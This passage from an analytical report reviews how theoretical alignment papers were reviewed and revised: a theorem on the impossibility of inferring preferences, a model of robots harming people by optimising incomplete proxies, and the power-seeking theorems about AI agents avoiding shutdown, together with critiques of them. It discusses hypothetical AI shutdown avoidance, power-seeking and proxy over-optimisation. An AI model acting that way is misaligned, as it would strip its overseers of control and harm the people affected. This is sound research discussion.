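Here B seems to be a record of the person's biases, and C is a constant large enough to cover several basic operations, such as reversing a pair. The inequality means that describing the policy and the biases together requires over 5C more bits than describing the policy alone. The conclusion follows almost directly, because a pair that determines both cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for both. Reviewer 3 wrote that the paper did not justify the assumption, and that the authors seemed to have picked the 5 to make the proof work.

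The larger C is, the stronger the assumption. If C is 100 bits, the biases must add more than 500 bits, about as much as 60 characters of text, which is easy to believe unless the biases follow from the policy. If C is a million bits, the assumption is much less obvious. A large C would also have weakened another theorem in the submission, which placed the absurd pairs in a group of the simplest pairs, numbering more than 2^(ℓ(π) + 4C). Even if C is 100, the 4C term multiplies the size of that group by about 10¹²⁰. The reviewer asked for an upper bound on C.

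After the rebuttal, Reviewer 3 found the explanation of the assumption convincing and raised the score. The reviewer still saw little novelty in the No Free Lunch theorem and advised emphasising the result about simplicity.

### What the authors changed

In the conference version, Mindermann and Armstrong credit the regret bound to Everitt and colleagues and present the failure of simplicity as their main result. They replace the inequality containing 5C with the conjecture, and acknowledge that the arguments for it are "mostly qualitative". They ended up claiming less, even though Reviewer 3 had accepted their defence.

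They did not supply the upper bound. The constant remains in the paper as a lower-case c, in the definition of a "reasonable" programming language as one whose basic operations add at most c bits. The paper relies on intuition for how small c must be. Some restriction like this is needed because anyone could invent a language in which the true pair is the single character 0.

The new wording can also be misread. An informal "Theorem 2" near the start of the argument includes the claim that some absurd pairs are simpler than the true one, which the paper later labels a conjecture. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, said in its summary that the paper shows that an AI favouring simpler hypotheses will come to prefer incorrect ones. The paper proves that incorrect pairs are close to the simplest, and argues without proof that the true pair is not.

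The conference version also has a sign error. A footnote gives one absurd pair a regret of −1 at each step, but regret under the paper's definition is never negative. The correct figure is +1, and nothing else in the paper depends on it.

### What human data could settle

Reviewer 1 wanted an experiment that recorded people's choices. Theorem 1 already assumes that the robot knows the whole policy, which includes every such choice, so no result could have supported or undermined the theorem. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a short proof of a similar limit. Suppose that two possible worlds produce exactly the same records, but the right action is *a* in one and *b* in the other. Any procedure that uses only the records chooses *a* with the same probability in both worlds, and likewise *b*. Those two probabilities add up to at most 1, so in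 at least one world the procedure is right no more than half the time. Longer records of the same kind do not help. The proof does not rule out learning preferences when the records differ.

An experimenter could also ask the participants what they want, but an answer is itself an action, and the robot has to decide whether to believe it. In an example from the paper's appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand, which loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence convinces her that he will. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Alice could say she wants the money in either case, so her statement helps only a robot that assumes she is sincere.

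*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one a physicist uses. Ambiguity of this kind also wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to predict Alice's play, but it matters for a robot that acts on her behalf, because the robot takes the reward function from the pair and maximises it.

Mindermann and Armstrong call the extra beliefs a robot needs "normative assumptions". Examples are that people are usually sincere, or that they usually do fairly well at getting what they want. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. The theorem implies only that such assumptions cannot all come from observing behaviour.

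Several other claims in the paper are empirical, and evidence about people does bear on them:

- People depart from rationality in systematic ways. Psychologists had tested this for decades, and the paper cites them, so a small new experiment would have added little.
- A person has one reward function. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes people who cannot rank some options at all. If an experimenter forces them to choose, they may pick x one day and y the next, and a fully rational person then looks like an error-prone one. Theorem 1 still holds for such a person's policy, but there is no single true pair to find.
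- The true pair is much more complex than the policy. An experiment could not measure this directly, though a short program that recovered people's biases from their behaviour would refute it.
- Existing methods go badly wrong in practice because of the ambiguity.

Reviewer 1's doubt about the last of these is a better argument than the complaint about missing participants, because a worst case that never occurs is of little interest to engineers. The paper says that current methods are "fundamentally and philosophically incapable" of finding a reasonable reward function, but it reports no system that inferred a harmful one. Reviewer 1 could also point to successes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes an assessment that the method has had "great success in predicting trajectories" and has helped steer self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

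The first of two replies is that the ambiguity researchers already knew about is mostly harmless. If the rewards for a and b are 3 and 2 instead of 1 and 0, a robot still picks a. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a more general version of this ambiguity. Adding a bonus to the reward for leaving each state, and subtracting a matching, discounted amount for entering the next, doesn't change the person's behaviour. The robot therefore can't detect the change, however rich its data, even if it knows exactly how the person plans. But a robot that maximises the altered reward in the same environment also behaves the same as before. Theorem 1 is about a different ambiguity, which allows the reward function to be reversed.

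The second reply is that predicting trajectories accurately does not show that the reward function is right. The minimiser in the table above predicts the person perfectly, so it would have received a perfect score in an experiment that measured only predictions.

An impossibility theorem can be useful even without a solution if it stops researchers from pursuing an approach that cannot work. NeurIPS now has a contribution type for negative results.

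### A test on simulated people

The closest experiment to the missing one appeared a year later, at ICML. Shah and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could learn from data how a person plans, without assuming a fixed theory of human error. They simulated twelve demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids with rewards on seven squares. Of the first six demonstrators, one was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or were overconfident or too cautious about the risk of slipping. The other six were noisy versions of these.

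A neural network served as the planner, and the algorithm adjusted the network and the reward functions to match 8,000 demonstrated policies. In one condition, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, which built in the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want. In the other, they skipped this step. They also compared training the planner and the rewards in turn with training them together.

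They measured how much true reward an agent would earn by planning optimally for the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. They also measured how often the learned planner and reward function predicted the demonstrator's next action after the walls had moved. The figures below are averages over the twelve demonstrators.

| Training | Assumes near-optimal people | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
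|---|---|---|---|
| In turn | Yes | 85.0% | 61% |
| In turn | No | −3.9% | 61% |
| Together | Yes | 86.4% | 61% |
| Together | No | 2.6% | 69% |

Without the assumption, the algorithms predicted behaviour as well or better, but the reward functions they inferred were worthless. Theorem 1 allows this failure, and here it happened in a working system. A test of predictions alone would have missed it. Shah and colleagues list exactly 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators in the last condition. This may be a reporting error, since identical figures are hard to explain if the algorithm learned from each demonstrator separately. When the algorithm trained the planner and the rewards in turn, the results varied between demonstrators but led to the same conclusion.

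Simulation suited this question better than human participants would have, because the researchers had written the true reward function and could score the inferred one against it. No one knows a real person's true reward function. Shah and colleagues still call the lack of real people and realistic tasks a core limitation, since simulated biases may not resemble human ones, and say that human data should come later.

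A simulation like this could have partly answered Reviewer 1's objection in 2018 by giving some evidence that the problem affects algorithms people might actually build. The experiment did not compare program lengths, so it provides no evidence for or against the conjecture.

Later work has mostly accepted the theorem and asked which assumptions to add. The choice matters a great deal. When Shah and colleagues' algorithm assumed perfect optimality and the demonstrator was optimal apart from random noise, the inferred reward function earned only 8.5% of the maximum. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved more generally that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward function. Reviewer 1's "close enough performances" therefore depend on how closely the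 assumed model matches people's actual behaviour, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard models as wrong in most applications.

A robot that knows a person's biases can even learn more from that person than from a rational one. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards beyond it, so the robot learns nothing about those rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows the robot where that reward is. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops another common assumption, that a person's policy stays fixed, and studies people who are still learning.

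*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) challenges the reasoning behind the conjecture. It argues that human values are not irreducibly complex, because people can predict what near-strangers value, even about outcomes those strangers have never considered. Many values follow from others. For example, someone who cares about almost anything will dislike a catastrophe that would destroy it. This makes it more plausible that a few assumptions would be enough to infer much of what people value. But the argument requires an AI system that already has a human-like theory of how goals and actions fit together, which is itself a normative assumption. A robot without that theory still could not rule out the minimiser in the second row of the table.

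Human data would be most useful for testing such assumptions. Shah and colleagues also tried a version in which the algorithm learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known reward functions, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. It obtained 89.5% of the maximum reward. Researchers could do the same with people by paying them for known outcomes, measuring their mistakes, and then inferring their goals in other tasks. They would have to assume that the participants want the money and that they make similar mistakes when nobody is paying them. Researchers could at least partly test the second assumption.

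## A theorem about incomplete objectives, and the question of real-world relevance (2020)

In 2020, NeurIPS accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a theoretical alignment paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell with no empirical results. None of its four reviewers asked for any, unlike the 2018 reviewer who wanted human data. The paper studies a robot whose proxy objective leaves out something people care about. It proves that under certain conditions the robot eventually makes people worse off, with no limit on how much worse. The reviewers mostly accepted the mathematics but argued about whether the assumptions were realistic, how much the results depended on them, and whether the results applied to any existing system.

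### A robot that optimises part of what people want

The model represents each state of the world s as L numbers called attributes, each measuring something that people want more of. A utility function U measures how good a state is for the human, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value.

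The human cannot describe all L attributes to the robot, so the proxy objective depends on only some of them. The robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy until it reaches the highest value the resource limit allows. If there is no highest value, the robot keeps raising the proxy. The human does not know what path the robot will take.

Suppose the human's utility is U = s₁ + 3s₂, where the attributes s₁ and s₂ can sum to at most 10 and neither can fall below 0. The world starts at (5, 5), where utility is 5 + 15 = 20. If the proxy is s₁ alone, the robot shifts everything from s₂ to s₁ and ends at (10, 0), which doubles the proxy but halves the human's utility to 10.

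The result depends heavily on the floor, and on which attribute the proxy leaves out.

| Proxy | Floor of the omitted attribute | Final state | Final utility (20 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0 | (10, 0) | 10 |
| s₁ | −100 | (110, −100) | −190 |
| s₂ | 0 | (0, 10) | 30 |
| s₂ | −100 | (−100, 110) | 230 |

With s₁ as the proxy, the human loses another 2 units of utility for each unit the floor drops. With s₂ as the proxy, the robot moves resources to the attribute the human values more, and the omission does no harm.

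### When every incomplete proxy does harm

Theorem 1 of the paper is that if the state settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", and in the third row of the table, (0, 10) is the best feasible state.

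Theorem 2 states that every incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm exactly when one condition holds. For every level of utility u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, must be compact. In this model, that means moving far enough in any direction either breaks the resource limit or brings utility below u. Unlimited harm means that, however low a level u someone picks, the robot ends at or below it if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

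The proof that compactness leads to harm has three steps:

1. Among the states with utility of at least u, compactness ensures that one has the highest proxy value.
2. From that state, it is possible to lower an omitted attribute and raise one in the proxy. If the floor is low enough, the new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value.
3. The robot therefore eventually passes the highest proxy value found among the states with utility of at least u. Any state with a higher value must have utility below u.

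The example in the table does not meet the condition, because someone could keep lowering s₁ and raising s₂ by the same amount forever, gaining utility throughout. Theorem 2 is a claim about all incomplete proxies together, and one of them is harmless in this example.

A curved resource limit restores the guarantee. *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper about this model by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives an example with two attributes, x and y, utility U = x + y, and the limit 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each extra unit of x uses twice as much of the resource as the one before. If x is the proxy and y cannot fall below 0, the robot ends near (4.25, 0). If y can fall to −100, the robot gives up 100 units of y to gain about 0.07 more of x, and utility drops to about −96. The example is symmetrical, so using y as the proxy is just as bad.

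### The two remedies

One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its starting value. Any increase in a suitably built proxy then also increases utility. In the first example, the robot could do nothing from (5, 5), because the whole budget is in use. From (2, 5), it could put the 3 spare units into s₁ and raise utility from 17 to 20.

The other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, since a robot could destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the human reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, which roughly means that it changes attributes no more than its gain in the proxy requires. The human builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per unit of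 resource spent. By Theorem 3, small improvements in that proxy also improve utility. The robot must move slowly enough for the human to update the proxy before this stops being true.

Neth's curved example shows why the updates matter. At (4, 2) utility is 6, and y is four times as sensitive as x, so the human picks y. As the robot trades x for y, utility rises to about 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32), the best feasible state. If nobody steps in, the robot continues to (0, 4.25), where utility falls to 4.25.

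With three or more attributes, the human can combine the remedies. At each step, the proxy covers only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible outcome.

### Four reviews

The NeurIPS review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) includes notes that three of the reviewers added after the rebuttal, which show who changed their mind and why.

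Reviewer 1 noted under "Correctness" that the paper had no empirical results, but did not hold this against it. The reviewer complained that the paper made strong assumptions without explaining them and "tries to seem more general than it really is", and restated most of the results in plain language to show this. For example, the reviewer reduced Proposition 2 to the remark that people can ignore dimensions they have fixed, and Theorem 2, roughly, to the claim that moving far avoids unlimited losses only if there is some way to move far without unlimited losses.

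That version of Theorem 2 makes it sound circular and omits that the result covers every incomplete proxy and every path the robot might take. But it gives a fair idea of how short the argument is. The reviewer was unsure whether this simplicity was a strength or a weakness, and initially rated the paper moderately below the acceptance threshold.

Reviewer 2 thought the main result was obvious because it is easy to construct examples in which omitting attributes greatly harms the user. But the theorem is about all incomplete proxies, and the last two rows of the table show that the obvious generalisation is false without a further condition. The reviewer also wanted the model connected to existing ones, such as reinforcement learning and economists' models of choice, and called the assumption that the utility function is increasing unjustified.

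Reviewer 3 liked the formalisation of an informal argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but doubted the remedies. The reviewer argued that holding omitted attributes constant can be a bad idea even when it is possible. For example, if the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, the robot has to keep cutting the tree back. The interactive remedy seems to require the human to know U and C to find the most sensitive attributes, but a human who knew U could give it to the robot directly.

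The second objection can be partly answered. Theorem 3 is about small changes, so the human needs to know only how much each attribute matters at the moment. The manager of a video website might be confident that it now needs more variety and less advertising, without knowing the right balance in every possible situation. This answer doesn't help with attributes that the human has forgotten or cannot measure, which are the main reason for worrying about incomplete objectives. Neth raises the same problem and suggests a less demanding rule: stop the robot when things seem to be getting worse. Even that can fail if the damage appears late or has another cause.

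Reviewer 4 wrote, "I fundamentally disagree with the setup of the problem." The reviewer objected that the model assumed an AI system that could perform arbitrary tasks, while engineers design and test real systems for specific ones. The reviewer also doubted that a single number could represent human preferences, and thought the paper had low significance.

The description of AI systems was reasonable in 2020, though it is out of date now. But the model requires only a system that can affect things its objective leaves out, and a program that ranks videos can do that without general abilities.

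### What the rebuttal changed

Reviewer 1 raised their score to 7 (on a longer scale than the six-point one used in 2025) because the authors planned to adopt the reviewer's main suggestion, a linear U and a convex C. The reviewer also welcomed more near-term examples but did not think acceptance should depend on them: "long-term safety work should be publishable in Neurips too." Reviewer 4 raised their score because a proposed reframing could connect the work to a near-term problem.

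Reviewer 3 kept the same evaluation, writing that the rebuttal had not really addressed the comments. Reviewer 2 added nothing. The two reviewers who raised their scores did so in response to promises about presentation. The theorems had not changed, and the objections to the remedies remained.

In the meta-review, which NeurIPS also published, the area chair listed three concerns: whether the results applied to current systems, whether the conditions were transparent, and a "more philosophical" one. The area chair considered only the transparency concern resolved, but decided that the paper's contributions outweighed the other two. The area chair also wrote, "I would like to see more theory papers such as this", and praised the paper for "formalizing accepted lore".

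Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, similarly called the paper a "nice formalization" of several points already in the alignment literature. Another contributor to the newsletter had long held an informal version of the model and was glad to see it made precise. Both valued the paper for formalizing familiar ideas, which is much the same reason Reviewer 2 gave for finding it obvious.

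Experiments might not have prevented the argument about realism. At the same conference, some reviewers of *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objected that its experiments used only grid worlds, simple rewards and deterministic environments, according to NeurIPS's meta-review. Doubts about significance were not unusual either. NeurIPS's meta-review of *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes early concern that the paper's framework for reward learning might be closer to a literature review than a real advance. In both cases, the authors' response helped persuade the reviewers.

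### Which assumptions matter

Reviewer 2 objected to the assumption that U rises with every attribute, while Reviewer 1 criticised the paper's "strict increase" assumptions as a group. The results about harm don't need the assumption about U. Neth observes that the proof of Theorem 1 uses only the facts that the proxy and C are increasing. The three steps above use only these facts plus compactness and continuity. Reviewer 1 also wrongly thought that many of the theorems need U and C to be additively separable, meaning that each is a sum of separate contributions from the attributes. Only Proposition 1, which gives one way to guarantee compactness, assumes this.

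The assumption about C means that lowering any omitted attribute always frees resources that the robot can use for its proxy. On a video website, for example, harming the community's well-being would always make room for more advertising revenue. But if users leave an unpleasant website and revenue falls as a result, the system has an incentive to protect well-being even though its objective omits it. A company could test whether the model fits its own website by running an experiment there.

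Neth objects that the compactness condition can hold when optimising the proxy is beneficial and fail when it is harmful. If the curved example starts at (2, 2), with floors of 0, the condition holds, but the robot raises utility from 4 to 4.25. The condition also rules out any utility function with a lowest value. If a formula squeezes x + y into the range from 0 to 1 without changing which states are better, the set is no longer compact, but the robot still ends in the same bad corner.

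Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. When this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they began. In the first example, the condition gives the right answer for both proxies when the floors are 0. Every state with s₂ = 0 has utility of at most 10, which is below the starting 20, but some states with s₁ = 0 are better than the start.

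Whether a result counts as harmful also depends on what it is compared with. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that theorists often compare an AI system with the best possible one, so their results cannot distinguish disappointing outcomes from disasters. Suppose the first example started at (3, 1), with utility 6. A robot maximising s₁ would end at (10, 0), where utility is 20 below the best feasible level but 4 higher than with no robot.

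Marklund and colleagues instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell compare it with the initial state, which is similar as long as the world would not otherwise have changed. The two comparisons differ for Reviewer 3's tree, which would have grown. To measure how bad a loss is, Marklund and colleagues add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A robot that knocks over a vase does some harm on this scale, but far less than a catastrophe would.

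### Does a simpler model make a better paper?

Reviewer 1 wondered whether the general theorems were only "nonlinear warps" of linear ones and guessed that this wasn't quite true, but for many utility functions it is. Suppose a person divides 20 hours between two activities, and each doubling of the hours spent on either adds one unit of utility. Utility is then log₂ h₁ + log₂ h₂, which is nonlinear, while the limit h₁ + h₂ ≤ 20 is linear. If x = log₂ h₁ and y = log₂ h₂, utility becomes x + y and the limit becomes 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, which is Neth's example. This substitution moves the diminishing returns from U to C without losing any information.

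A linear U is a good simplification when the attributes contribute to utility separately. It can be inaccurate when the value of one attribute depends on another, as when variety in a feed is worth little unless the content is also accurate. But it lets a reader draw the model and see why the robot optimizes too far.

If the resource limit C is linear as well as the utility U, no example meets the condition of Theorem 2, because there is always some direction in which a person could move forever without losing utility or breaking the limit. The interactive remedy also becomes unnecessary. In the first example, the sensitivities are 1 and 3 everywhere, so the human could choose s₂ once and never update the proxy.

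In the conference version, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell kept the theorems general, left every proof in the supplement, and used a linear U only in a new example. They therefore only partly carried out the plan for which Reviewer 1 had raised the score. Some of the proofs needed little space; the June supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), proves Theorem 1 in three sentences and Proposition 2 in one line. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later moved the proofs into the main text of a revised version.

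Other changes did make the paper clearer. The June supplement names compactness as the key criterion in Theorem 2, while the published paper adds that an omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The supplement sometimes writes the condition using a set S without making clear whether S accounts for the floors. If it does, even the first example meets the condition, because the floors limit how far anyone can move. The published version writes out the intended set each time. Reviewer 3 had objected to a claim that interactivity was "necessary", and the published abstract calls it "desirable".

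The longer proofs received less attention. Reviewer 3 had read the short ones and skimmed the rest, and Reviewer 4 had not checked the proofs in detail. No reviewer mentioned two problems in the paper. The first is a wrong subscript in Proposition 4, present in all three versions, which makes the proxy refer to the included attributes twice and omit the others. Readers can correct this from Theorem 3. The second is a small gap in the proof of Theorem 3, which replaces the sensitivity of each attribute in the proxy with a common lower value. This step is valid for attributes that rise but not for those that fall, and an efficient robot may lower one attribute in the proxy to raise another. The theorem is probably still true, because the robot would make that trade only in favour of the more sensitive attribute.

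### The example that made the paper more relevant

The new example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. A cap of 100 on the sum of the squares of the four attributes represents users' limited attention.

The system might start at (1, 1, 7, 7), where diversity and well-being are high and utility is 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where utility peaks at 20, and then continue to about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0), where utility is 14.1. The example is easy to follow, and it shows how optimizing a proxy can raise utility at first and then reduce it below its starting level.

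However, the loss is modest, and lower floors would not make it any larger. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity from 0 to −5 would use up attention instead of freeing it. The system would therefore stop at 0 even if the floor were −100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that the example meets the conditions of Theorem 2, but once an attribute can be negative, the example breaks the assumption that C rises with every attribute. The example was added to show the paper's relevance, and it illustrates a proxy that goes wrong, but it cannot illustrate the unlimited harm in the main theorem. Replacing the squares with powers of 2 (2ˣ instead of x²), as in Neth's limit, would have fixed this without complicating the utility function.

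## The power-seeking theorems, their long appendix and the later dispute (2021)

Some alignment researchers argue that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid shutdown and gather resources, because both help with most goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form, known as the instrumental convergence thesis. In 2021, NeurIPS accepted a theoretical alignment paper on the subject, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, as a spotlight, a distinction for a small share of accepted papers. In it, Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in many Markov decision processes (MDPs), most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The main critics accept the proofs but dispute what they imply about real AI systems.

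### Why two final states beat one

Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* explains the idea with a small game. An agent can take candy or wait, and if it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug. Taking any of the three ends the game, and the agent stays in that final state forever, collecting the state's reward at every step. If it cares enough about the future, only the final state matters.

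Suppose each final state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Ties then have probability zero, and each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward. Chocolate or the hug is therefore best two times in three, so waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown. If shutdown is one final state and an agent that stays on can reach 99 other final states, shutdown is best for only 1% of reward functions.

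The paper defines the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from s, and the expectation averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, candy has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Waiting leads to a state with a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

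### The symmetry theorem

The later versions of the theorem start from any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. This avoids assuming that designers draw rewards at random, which they do not. If the rewards are 3 for candy, 2 for chocolate and 1 for the hug, there are six arrangements. Candy gets the 3 in two of them, and chocolate or the hug gets it in the other four. With any three different numbers, the count is the same for the highest one.

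The main theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. That average depends on the share of time they eventually spend in each state, which I will call a long-run pattern.

 In the candy game, each final state gives one pattern, with all of the agent's time in that state.

The theorem applies to two sets of patterns, D and D′, if swapping some pairs of states turns D′ into part of D and the patterns in these two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be optimal. Under these conditions, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards favour D as favour D′.

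The proof swaps the rewards of candy and chocolate. If candy was best before the swap, chocolate is best after it, so waiting is favoured. Different arrangements of rewards stay different after the swap, so those that favour candy cannot outnumber those that favour waiting.

The word "most" in the paper's abstract therefore refers only to the number of arrangements, with each counted once, however likely a designer is to choose it.

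### Qualifications in the appendix

The paper is 12 pages long with its references and 44 with its appendices. In the January 2023 version, the main text has 22 numbered definitions and no experiments, and the proofs are in Appendix E. Simulating the candy game would only have confirmed the two-in-three count.

The appendices also describe limits of the result. Appendix B shows that the action leading to more power is not always the one more likely to be optimal. In its example, with uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. For those functions, going through the more powerful state is a detour. Appendix C explains that, under the paper's definition, a person has the power to win the lottery because some policy picks the winning ticket. The main text mentions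 the detour in one sentence and Appendix C only in a footnote.

The NeurIPS listing for *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* has the keyword "Theory" but shows no reviews, and searches did not find them elsewhere, so this report has no record of what the reviewers said about the experiments, notation or proofs. The nearest substitute is Turner's comment on reviewing in general. Replying to a detailed forum review of the blog post, he wrote that academic reviewers with "a clear grasp of the work" were rare, but that several had reviewed his papers well that year.

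### What a forum reader found

In mid-2021, before the conference accepted the paper, a reader posted a long criticism on a forum for alignment researchers after spending more than 40 hours on it. The reader counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and complained that the paper never described in simple terms which MDPs its main claim covered. Turner agreed that this needed a clearer explanation. He had focused on shutdown partly because it meets the conditions automatically, which saved space in the main text.

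One of the reader's examples was a one-way street. Suppose it has five parking places, the last of which stands for shutdown. A car that stays at the first place keeps all five within reach. But if the rewards are random, the first place is best only one time in five, so the car should usually drive on and give up an option. Turner replied, also correctly, that most optimal policies still avoid ending at the last place, which is likewise best only one time in five. The theorem covers where agents end up, while the abstract's phrase "seek power" sounds like a claim about each step. A later version of the paper warns about this difference and describes the case where both claims hold, a fork whose two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns.

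The reader's objection about Pac-Man was more technical. According to the paper, optimal policies tend to avoid dying in the game, because death leads to a single "game over" state while survival leads to thousands of others. The reader imagined a version in which one ghost always moves at random. A surviving player then never settles in one state, because the ghost's position is part of the state. In the long run, the player might spend 60% of the time in one state and 40% in another. Swapping states cannot turn "100% game over" into that pattern, so the theorem no longer applies.

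This gap can change whether most reward functions favour survival. Suppose high rewards are more common than low ones, so that the chance of a reward below x is x² and the average reward is 2/3. If there are only a few ways to survive, and each spreads the player's time evenly over many states, then every way of surviving earns an average reward close to 2/3. The reward for the game-over state is a single draw, which exceeds 2/3 with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, so most reward functions favour dying. A real game offers a huge number of ways to survive, and one of them may well do better, but the theorem does not establish that. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the January 2023 version that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet.

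The text changed in other places too:

| Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|
| Optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase | They tend to avoid *immediately* breaking it |
| For most prior beliefs about the reward function, one should expect optimal policies to seek power | Most reward functions make it optimal to seek power |
| A theorem shows that farsighted optimal agents usually acquire resources | The authors conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources |

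The first change followed an objection from the same reader. Swapping the rewards for an intact and a broken vase turns every reward function that favours one into a function that favours the other, so equally many functions favour each outcome. The reader also rejected the narrower claim, and an agent that wants the vase broken does seem to have no reason to wait. The second change matters more, because a count of reward functions is a forecast only if the functions are equally likely.

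The third change came between the second and seventh versions, before the reader's criticism, and does not show that the old proof was wrong. But John Wentworth, whose forum review Turner praised, explained why resources are hard to discuss in this model. Each state of an MDP is a single object with no parts, so the model has no natural way to represent a quantity of money or fuel that several agents compete for. Turner replied, "You're right."

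### Thorstad's critique

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines what the theorem contributes to the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to cause a catastrophe. The argument needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

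The theorem is about keeping options open, and the paper applies it to avoiding shutdown. An agent that wants to save whales also has reason to stay on. Shutdown avoidance becomes dangerous when an agent already has a harmful goal, and the theorem does not show that agents will have such goals. The conjecture about resources would help fill this gap, but the paper offers little argument for it.

Thorstad's second objection starts with an agent that can either shut down or reach one of four other final states. With random rewards, shutdown is best one time in five. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a set of 16 connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. One of these states is best 16 times in 20, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep forever.

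If that conclusion is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI systems harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states is weak evidence about shutdown too. The second is much more plausible, and it is a serious problem for treating the count as a probability. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Another forum critic had similarly argued that if each state also includes a log of past actions, an agent faces the same choices as before, but with independent rewards every state has equal power.

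The third objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad imagines assigning values of 1, −100, −150 and −500 to helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering an old woman. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 give a crime the highest value. This does not mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing did not give him one of these arrangements at random.

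Training does not pick a reward function at random. Turner and colleagues say much the same in a footnote. In their discussion, they add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. The central disagreement is over how hard this is. The theorem cannot settle that question, which requires evidence about how training shapes what AI systems pursue.

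Thorstad offers limited evidence on this point. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the harm in a conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of how a more capable system would act.

Thorstad had also objected, in the earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that the models represent AI systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. The objection is fair if someone uses the theorem to predict behaviour, but it does not affect the mathematical result, which concerns only what would maximise a given reward function.

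### The authors' side

The paper states that its results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. In the 2021 exchange, the forum reader objected that the title could still give people the wrong impression. Turner replied that he had already hedged more carefully than most authors, and that it was possible to hedge too much.

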